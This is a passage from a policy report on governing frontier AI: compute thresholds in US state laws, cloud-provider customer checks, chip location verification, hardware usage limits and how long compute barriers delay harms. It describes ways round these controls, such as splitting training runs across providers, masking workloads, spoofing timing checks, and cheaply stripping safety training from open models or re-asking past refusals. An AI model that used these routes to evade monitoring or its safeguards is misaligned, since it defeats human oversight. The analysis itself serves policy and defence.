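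New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers must register by 1 January, and Illinois requires a similar filing. Neither filing is a permit that officials can refuse because a model looks dangerous, and none of the four laws limits the size of a training run.

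Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It is the first US law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. The auditor can see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act, which mostly means checking that the developer has written the required documents and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

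Federal law could displace all three state laws. An executive order already directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects New York's and California's to be prime targets. In July 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

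### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI knew of more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Maldonado cites Epoch AI projections of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If growth has kept to these paths, roughly 60 models now exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 and fewer than 30 exceed the American threshold of 10^26. Nobody outside the companies can give an exact count, because developers keep the training compute of many models secret.

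Far fewer companies than models are over the threshold, since each leading developer has several such models. The number of companies will grow as computing gets cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that the cost of training a 10^26 FLOP model will fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Many firms far from the frontier could afford that. The revenue test will spare the smaller ones most of the paperwork, but it will also spare a start-up that has raised billions from investors and has no revenue, however capable its model.

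### The case for a cheap filter, and Hooker's reply

Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that training compute is the best available first test of which general-purpose models deserve attention. It tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it from hardware records. Testing for dangerous capabilities measures risk more directly, but it takes experts and time, and it can't begin until there is a model to test. They want a FLOP count to determine who must notify the government and undergo closer evaluation. The results of that evaluation, rather than the FLOP count, should then determine which safeguards a model needs.

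Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, describes the link between compute and risk as highly uncertain and quickly changing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better methods and data let a small model do what once took a large one, so a threshold chosen in 2023 may not identify the dangerous models of 2027.

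Much of this disagreement is about which mistakes are acceptable in a filter. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to file a report and perhaps undergo an audit, which a company that can pay for 10^26 FLOP can manage. Missing a dangerous model is worse because nothing in the state laws would trigger a later review. Hooker's criticism therefore matters most for highly capable models that stay below the threshold, and developers have several ways to make them.

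Reinforcement learning is the easiest case for a threshold because the state laws explicitly count it. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at each task, and most of the operations may go into writing those attempts rather than adjusting the parameters. The statutes do not specify whether to count failed attempts or the computing used to generate artificial training text. The EU Act's recitals include the computing used to generate such text in the total.

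Inference compute does not count toward the threshold, although a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes a hundred attempts and keeps the best. Suppose one developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and gives customers quick answers, while another stops at 8 × 10^25 but lets its model work on each problem for hours. The second system may well be more dangerous, but only the first developer has legal duties. Defenders of the threshold can fairly reply that models learn to use long reasoning well during training, which does count, and that big models therefore usually benefit most from extra inference, but the second developer would still be exempt.

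Thresholds work least well for models made from other models. A company can distil a large model into a small one, prune parameters that contribute little, or fine-tune a model that somebody else has published. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. A company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^24 of its own has a model above the threshold, but it isn't a frontier developer under California's definition because it did not use that much compute itself. This spares thousands of small businesses pointless reporting, but it also means that a company could remove a published model's safeguards without taking on any duty under the Act.

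European Commission guidelines from July 2025 partly address this by making a company that modifies a model responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A fine-tuning job that uses 1% of the original compute is far below that threshold.

### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to change the compute threshold. The European Commission can do this without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt any changes.

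A threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far would rise automatically as runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. GPT-6 Astra was trained with about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so that threshold would now be about 9.4 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 in the state laws. This makes 10^26 a reasonable choice for now, and the objection is to keeping it fixed. The drawback of a relative threshold is that developers would have to know how much compute their rivals had used. California's yearly review must consider whether a company can tell, before it starts training, if the law will cover it, and companies often could not tell under a relative threshold.

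Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better training methods. If a new method reaches a given pretraining loss with a third of the usual compute, a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP using that method would count as 1.2 × 10^26. This would address part of Hooker's complaint. But regulators would need to know each developer's secret methods and agree on a baseline, so the measure would lose much of the simplicity that makes raw compute attractive.

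Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Capabilities are the right thing to measure, but an agency cannot test every model, so it would still need a way to choose which ones to test. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful systems, much as financial regulators supervise whole institutions as well as individual products. Duties would then apply to a company whether it used its computing power for training, inference or distillation. Such a system would not cover small newcomers or anyone who modifies a published model.

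The strongest combination is probably a training-compute threshold, duties that cover a large developer's whole business, and a power to designate exceptional models below the threshold. The EU has the threshold and the designation power, while the states have the threshold and some of the company-wide duties. These measures help little if a developer miscounts its compute or lies.

### What a cloud provider could do

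*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and co-authors, proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. A provider could keep records of large customers, verify what they say about themselves and their work, and enforce rules by withholding access to chips. The paper divides verification into checks of the customer's identity, the type of workload and the amount of compute.

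No law requires the full process, but it could work as follows. A start-up asks a provider for 20,000 H100s for 90 days. At sign-up, the provider takes the company's legal name, address and payment details, finds out who ultimately owns it, and checks those names against sanctions lists. Banks do much the same when they open an account. A customer who wants eight chips for a weekend would go through only the basic checks.

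The provider then calculates how much computing the order could supply. The order comes to 43 million chip-hours, which is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of the chips' peak speed on 16-bit numbers, or 1.5 × 10^26 at full speed. The provider therefore cannot rule out a model above the American threshold, so it asks the start-up what it intends to train, whether the job continues an earlier one and, if so, how much compute the earlier job used. It could also check the list of registered large developers that New York's law requires the state to publish.

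Once the job is running, the provider compares it with the customer's description. If a customer said it was serving a chatbot but appears to be training a model, the provider would ask for an explanation. If the explanation was not credible, the provider could report the customer to a regulator, refuse to extend the contract or cut off access. Cutting off access needs a clear legal standard and a quick appeal, because a mistaken shutdown of 20,000 chips would waste almost $1 million a day at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

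### Telling what a job is without reading it

A provider can recognise a large training run from the outside. The chips must share their adjustments to the parameters after every small batch of text, so thousands of them exchange bursts of data at regular intervals, and their power use rises and falls together. The system also periodically saves a copy of the unfinished model, and the copy's size roughly indicates the number of parameters. Inference, by contrast, usually runs on many small groups of chips that work mostly independently. Requests come from outside, and traffic often follows the users' daily schedule.

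A cloud provider can estimate that a job has used 5 × 10^25 FLOP without access to the customer's text or code, but it can't tell whether the model is learning chemistry or customer service. Even the FLOP estimate depends on the number format, since an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it alternates between writing answers and adjusting the model, so it resembles both inference and training. A customer trying to hide its activity could add meaningless traffic or vary the timing of its work, though this would waste expensive chip time.

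Splitting the work would be an easier way to escape notice. Running one job at several distant sites at once is slow, but a customer can train in stages, using one provider for a month, then copying the saved model to a second provider and continuing there. With four providers, a 10^26 FLOP run becomes four jobs of 2.5 × 10^25, and each provider sees an order well below the American threshold. The customer could also split the work among several subsidiaries at a single provider, which is why the ownership check matters.

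Regulators could respond by setting the reporting threshold for providers well below the legal threshold and adding up the compute reported for each customer. This would work for providers under their authority, but a customer could still run one stage of training in a country that does not take part, or on its own chips. Google and Meta own most of their chips, so they have no independent provider to make the report.

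### The 2024 proposal and the rule now in force

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement was based on Biden's 2023 order. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule, and the reporting requirement lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the 2023 order.

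The closest rule now in force is the remote-access rule of November 2026, but its checks cover customers' ownership and chip numbers, not what they are training. The state laws don't require cloud providers to check this either, because New York's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine reads it, excludes companies that only host other people's models, and the definitions in California's and Illinois's laws cover only those who train models.

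Privacy is the main objection to going further. Hospitals, banks and law firms keep confidential information in the cloud, and many would object to a provider monitoring their work for the government. Foreign customers might move to providers outside US jurisdiction. Supporters, including Heim and co-authors, reply that providers can do most of this monitoring with data they already collect for billing and maintenance, without opening customers' files. A duty that began at 10^26 FLOP would also affect very few customers, none of them ordinary users.

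That answer works well for the hospital but less well for an AI developer, whose rivals would pay to know when its next big training run began and how many chips it used. Google and Microsoft rent chips to companies whose models compete with their own. They can already see much of this information, but a legal duty would require them to analyse it and keep the results. Sending reports straight to a regulator and limiting who inside the provider may see them would reduce the problem, but lowering the reporting threshold to catch split jobs would expose more companies to it. At 10^25 FLOP, the checks would begin at about 2,900 H100s running for 100 days, which would bring in many more companies, most of them far from the frontier.

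## Location checks and usage limits built into chips

Cloud providers cannot report on chips that a developer owns or that smugglers have taken to another country. Several proposals would therefore build checks into the chips themselves. The mildest would reveal roughly where a chip is, while stronger ones would slow the chip down or stop it when its owner breaks a rule.

### How a location check works

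The leading proposals for checking a chip's location rely on timing messages sent over the internet rather than on GPS. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

Each advanced AI chip contains its own secret key, which it uses to sign messages. Other computers can check the signature to confirm which chip produced it, a process called attestation. In a location check, a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the round trip. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare a signed reply in advance.

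Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, which limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a signal makes the round trip over fibre in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. If a server in Singapore gets a signed answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre, so the absolute limit for a 10-millisecond round trip is 1,500 km.

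A slow answer proves much less than a fast one. A delay of 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Johor on a bad connection, because every extra millisecond adds 100 km to how far away the chip could be. The check can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a slow answer is only a reason to investigate.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned proposal based on interviews with seven academics, describes how to narrow the estimate. Landmark servers first measure how long messages take to travel between them, to learn how delay relates to distance on local networks. Several servers then contact the chip, typically 20 times each, and each keeps the fastest reply, which is the one least affected by congestion. Their combined estimates outline the area where the chip probably is. The servers repeat the process over hours or days before flagging a chip.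 In published tests, such methods were precise to about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similarly precise in the United States with 450. That is enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, though chips near a restricted country's border would need more servers around them.

### What a location check can miss

The secret key must stay inside the chip. Most AI chips need an ordinary processor beside them to handle the messages, and that processor must not be able to copy the key. The landmark servers must also be where their operator says they are and report accurate times. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn that a well-equipped smuggler could distort the timing or take over a server. They recommend more servers near high-risk countries and a central register of where each chip belongs.

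A bigger problem is that the check works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping, and a smuggled chip may never respond. The register would at least show which chips were not responding. Officials could then inspect the site, or tell the owner to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy within a day or two.

Signed answers would also help inspectors, because a working chip's signature is much harder to copy than a serial-number label. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro arranged for inspectors to see dummy servers with copied labels after the real ones had gone to China.

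Location checks don't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location is only meaningful in context. A chip in Singapore would pass every location check even if a developer in Beijing were renting it, so these checks cannot replace the November 2026 rule on remote access.

The technology is at an early stage. Researchers have run a basic prototype on H100s, and Google reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, although it controls both the chips and the buildings that house them. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that new chip software would cost under $1 million and the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about the price of 30 AI servers.

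Estimates of how long it would take to put these controls in place range from six months to four years, probably because they assume different levels of security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which gives the longer estimate, says the H100 chip's protection against reinstalling old firmware (the basic software that runs the chip) is probably not secure enough. A system that could withstand tampering by a determined owner might therefore need new chips.

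*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that location checks would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It favours timed checks backed by physical inspections. It also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales, because otherwise the duty to report a missing chip could fall on the person who smuggled it.

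### Licences that expire and limits on connections

An expiring licence would be a short file, signed by a regulator or manufacturer, that allows one specific chip to do a set amount of work. The chip would check the signature, count its operations, and slow down or stop when the allowance ran out. At 40% of peak speed, a licence for 3.4 × 10^21 operations would keep an H100 running for about 100 days. A licence could have an end date instead, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

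This would deal with smuggled chips that avoid contact, since they would get no renewal and would lose most of their value within months. But anyone who stole the signing key could license every chip, and a failure in the renewal system could stop a data centre serving lawful customers. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests slowing or disabling chips that fail their checks, but only after thorough tests of the system's accuracy and security.

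Another approach limits how many chips can work together, which would restrain training much more than inference. Suppose H100s could form fast connections only within approved groups of 256 chips. One group would need more than 30 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but it could serve a finished model to customers immediately.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes a design for encrypted clusters, in which approved chips would encrypt their traffic with shared keys so that chips without the keys could not join. Nvidia has already sold a much cruder version. After the 2022 export controls, it made chips for China with slower connections, but those limits were fixed at the factory. Connection limits would be less effective at restraining reinforcement learning, because small groups of chips can generate the model's practice attempts separately.

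### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A fixed limit may become outdated while the chip is still in use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes flexHEG, hardware whose rules can be changed after sale. The AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, which could enforce the rules. For example, it could block the AI chip from joining a run of more than 10,000 chips unless several named parties had signed their approval. The guarantee processors could also communicate to apply a rule across a whole cluster, and they could sign statements about what a training run had done.

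If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that erased the chip's secret keys. Without them, the chip could no longer prove that it was following the rules. A stricter version would also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. With strong enough protection, location would matter much less, because the rules would apply wherever the chip was.

FlexHEG is still a set of designs. In a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Petrie and Aarne consider designing new chips, adding hardware to existing ones, and changing firmware or other software. Software changes are the quickest to make but also the easiest for a chip's owner to undo. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. The AI chips already in use, equivalent to about 44 million H100s, have no FlexHEG enclosure.

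| Mechanism | What people must trust | What exists | New hardware needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip's key, the landmark servers and the register | A basic H100 prototype and optional Nvidia software | Not for a basic version |
| Expiring licence | The chip's counter and whoever signs licences | Chip keys and signature checks | Probably, to resist tampering |
| Connection limit | The chip's connection controls and whoever approves groups | Chips with slower connections fixed at the factory | Probably, if the limit must be adjustable |
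| FlexHEG | The enclosure, the guarantee processor and whoever sets the rules | Designs | Yes, for strong protection |

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, deals only with the location of chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version unanimously in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That version gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, up from 180 days in the original bill.

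The department could choose timed location checks, but it could also accept site inspections or statements from companies, so the mechanism need not be in the chip, despite its name. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so smugglers could have time to prepare.

Supporters stress that the Act does not call for a remote off switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The group describes this as a prohibition, but the clause only means that the Act itself does not require an off switch. A manufacturer could still add one, or a later law could require it.

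The Act is not yet law. It is part of a defence bill that the House Rules Committee was due to consider on 9 December 2026, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). If the president signs the bill in December and the one-year deadline still applies, the department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

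### Nvidia's software and China's suspicions

In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). The company has been less open about whether it could help stop the smuggling. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

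Nvidia's software supports Foster's account. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report, describes a program that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. This work led to Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that Nvidia now presents mainly as a way to keep an inventory, detect faults and check chips for tampering. The tampering check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the H100's generation. Because installation is optional, a smuggler would presumably not install the software.

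In summer 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether the H20 chip contained hidden controls. Nvidia denied it and has since repeated that its chips have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways in). China had good reason to think that some American lawmakers wanted such controls, because Foster's original plan, described in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. That is not evidence that the H20 contained them, and the accusation may also have suited a government that wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

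### Security, sales and power over foreign users

Any new way for outsiders to contact a chip gives attackers something to exploit. The risk from a location check looks small, since the exchange only has to include a random number and a signature. Software experts cited in The Star's report think Nvidia could add such a check without weakening its chips' security. Licences are much riskier because an attacker who blocked renewals could stop thousands of chips at once. A long grace period would give operators time to fix the problem, but it would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

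The register raises stronger surveillance worries than the check itself, because spies and competitors would want to see it. A timed message reveals a chip's approximate location but nothing about the data it is processing. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including power use and how busy each chip is, but customers agree to this. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by the US government run the servers, which would at least keep Nvidia from monitoring its own customers on the government's behalf.

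Chip companies also fear that foreign buyers will avoid chips that send information to the US government. Three firms dispute this in a letter to Congress covered in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, but they develop location technology and would profit from the law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues more convincingly that officials could approve more exports if they could check where the chips went. Malaysian buyers have needed a licence for advanced chips since November 2026, so many might accept a location check in return for quicker approval. Huawei also makes too few chips to replace Nvidia in the next few years, which limits how many customers Nvidia could lose.

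The hardest objection to answer is that a government that controlled licence renewals would gain power over other countries. It could shut down a foreign hospital's AI system or a rival's research during an unrelated trade dispute. Promises not to do so would be hard to rely on, because American chip policy changed direction twice in 2026. One remedy is to require signatures from several countries before a rule changes or a licence lapses. Foreign buyers would have more reason to trust such a chip, but the United States would have to give up sole control, and a country that opposed enforcement might be able to block it.

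## How long a compute barrier lasts and which harms it can delay

Export controls, customer checks and usage limits on chips can limit how much compute a developer can use. These controls become less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. How quickly this happens determines which harms the controls can prevent and which they can only delay.

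### The barrier formula

Suppose the first model with some new ability takes C operations to train. Better methods cut that requirement by a factor of g each year, so after t years it is C ÷ g^t. A developer with 1/k of the leader's compute can afford C ÷ k operations. It reaches the ability when g^t = k, which gives:

t = ln k ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute (k = 100), the delay is 4.2 years if g is 3 and 2 years if g is 10.

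The delay grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so tightening a limit lengthens the delay less than proportionally. At g = 10, cutting a rival from a hundredth of the leader's compute to a thousandth adds only one year. In 100 days, the 758 H100s that fit under the US remote-access limit perform about 1/360 of the operations used to train GPT-6 Astra. A developer training on those chips would match that model in 5.4 years at g = 3 and 2.6 years at g = 10.

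The formula assumes that the follower's compute stays fixed. If it grows by a factor of h each year, ln g becomes ln(g × h). According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before. At g = 3 and k = 100, a follower with a constant budget therefore waits 3.4 years instead of 4.2. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a follower that kept up that pace would wait only 1.7 years. A compute barrier therefore gains much more time if it stops the follower's compute from growing than if it only lowers the level from which that compute grows.

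### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers estimate g by comparing the performance of existing models with the compute each one took. Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools this figure with several others and uses 1.9 as the low end of its range.

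Estimates based on broader tests are mostly higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 by comparing training compute with the length of tasks models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates 6, or 9 for frontier models alone.

The highest figure, about 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Berkeley nonprofit that wants governments to halt frontier development. Its analysis tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of ability, which is close to what a follower needs to know. But each trend rests on few models, and the 60 depends on subjective weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of these estimates by Anson Ho, lists a median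 of 16 from the same work. Ho's own best guess is 10.

| Estimate | g per year | Delay for k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, low end | 1.9 | 7.2 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | 3.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6 | 2.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier models | 9 | 2.1 years |
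| Epoch AI, best guess (80% range) | 10 (2 to 50) | 2 years (6.6 to 1.2) |
| MIRI | 60 | 1.1 years |

All of these estimates rest on little data. A delay of two to four years for k = 100 seems a reasonable guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The rate may also differ between large and small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained older and newer designs at small scale and found that the newer ones gain more as compute increases. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000. If so, someone with very little compute waits longer than the formula suggests. However, the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates the trend to models 100,000 times bigger.

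AI systems that do AI research could raise g. Analyses of this depend heavily on r, the return on research. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each gain in efficiency supports enough extra AI researchers to make the next gain come sooner. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho doubts them because much of the past improvement may have come from training bigger models rather than more research, which would make compute a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises another obstacle from a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell: millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up the work and combine their results.

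Ho estimates that if AI research becomes automated, there is about a 15% chance of a hundred-thousand-fold gain in a single year. Such a gain would cut the delay for k = 100 to about five months. A smaller rise, from g = 10 to g = 100, would cut that delay from two years to one.

### Why the largest developers stay ahead

Better methods help the leading developers too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect lets more people afford a given ability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect gives everyone a better model for the same money, so by the time a small firm can reproduce an old model, the leader has usually built a stronger one.

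Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous abilities will appear first at the companies that spend the most on compute. A government can therefore get early warning by watching a few developers, and the barrier formula roughly estimates how long that warning lasts. A compute lead matters less where extra performance stops being useful. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve while others caught up.

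Their model at first assumes that everyone gets new methods at the same time, but companies can keep methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. If AI systems at the leading companies start discovering better methods, the companies may keep those secret too. Automated research could then increase their lead at first, and shorten the time the compute barrier lasts only once the methods leak or followers have AI systems that are equally good at research.

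### Distillation and open weights

The formula describes a follower that trains a model from scratch, but distillation avoids much of that work. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. At g = 3, better methods would take more than three years to produce the same saving. Distillation cannot by itself take a follower past the model it copies. Developers also try to block customers who collect outputs in bulk, partly by sharing information with one another.

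When a company publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), others can use the model without training their own. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Public benchmarks may overstate these models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

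Running such a model takes more than a home computer but far less than a training cluster. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Both have 2.8 trillion parameters, so they should need similar hardware. vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, includes a set-up with 16 Nvidia H200 chips in its guide *Kimi-K3* (2026). The cloud company Hyperstack got K3 working on 32 H100s, which it rents out for a total of $64 an hour. Anyone can therefore run a model a few months behind the frontier for about $1,500 a day. The 758 H100s under the US limit could hold 23 copies.

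Chip shortages may even encourage developers to publish their weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips. A control that leaves a developer short of inference compute could therefore speed up the spread of its models.

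### What compute limits can do about each harm

The table gives a judgement for each harm.

| Harm | Limits on training | Limits on inference | Customer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Delay, often by months | Little effect except on very large campaigns | Little effect |
| Biological weapons | Delay general models but miss narrow tools | Little effect | Little effect |
| Fraud and everyday misuse | No effect on existing abilities | No effect | No effect |
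| Loss of control | Could prevent | Could contain, with great difficulty | Little effect |
| Runaway self-improvement | Could prevent | Could slow | Miss developers that own their chips |
| Concentration of power | Reduce or worsen, depending on who is exempt | Reduce or worsen, depending on who is exempt | May worsen |

The evidence is best for cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. Breaking into one of these networks takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model of June 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3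 in October.

A few months matter a good deal at the current pace. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that measures hacking ability by how long a task would take a human. Since 2024, the length of hacking tasks that AI can handle has doubled every 5.7 months.

Limits on inference would do little to prevent these attacks because they are so cheap. One attempt on the simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These networks had no active defenders, so real ones should be harder to attack. But Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A cloud provider would see only a small, ordinary order. The developer of a closed model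 can watch for misuse and ban the user, but nobody can do that to someone running an open-weight model privately. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused AISI's requests, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Compute limits leave a large gap in protection against biological weapons. A limit on training can delay general-purpose models that would coach an amateur through making a pathogen, but not specialised design tools that need as little compute as AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. That is a thousandth of the threshold for biological models in the 2023 US executive order, and one H100 could do it in three days. Delay is also worth less in biology than in computer security, because defenders with a better model may still find no cure for an agent that someone designed with a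 weaker one.

Fraud, fake reviews and harassment need only AI abilities that are already widespread. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that can run on a gaming computer trail the frontier by a year or less, so a criminal doesn't need a data centre. The safeguards on such models can also be removed cheaply. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. Banks, phone companies and the police are better placed to deal with these harms than anyone who controls chips.

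Loss of control is different because the danger starts with the developer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments should prevent anyone from training a model that poses this risk, because a large training run is easier to control than copies of the finished model. Once the model existed, its owner would struggle to prove to rivals that every copy had been deleted, since the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte.

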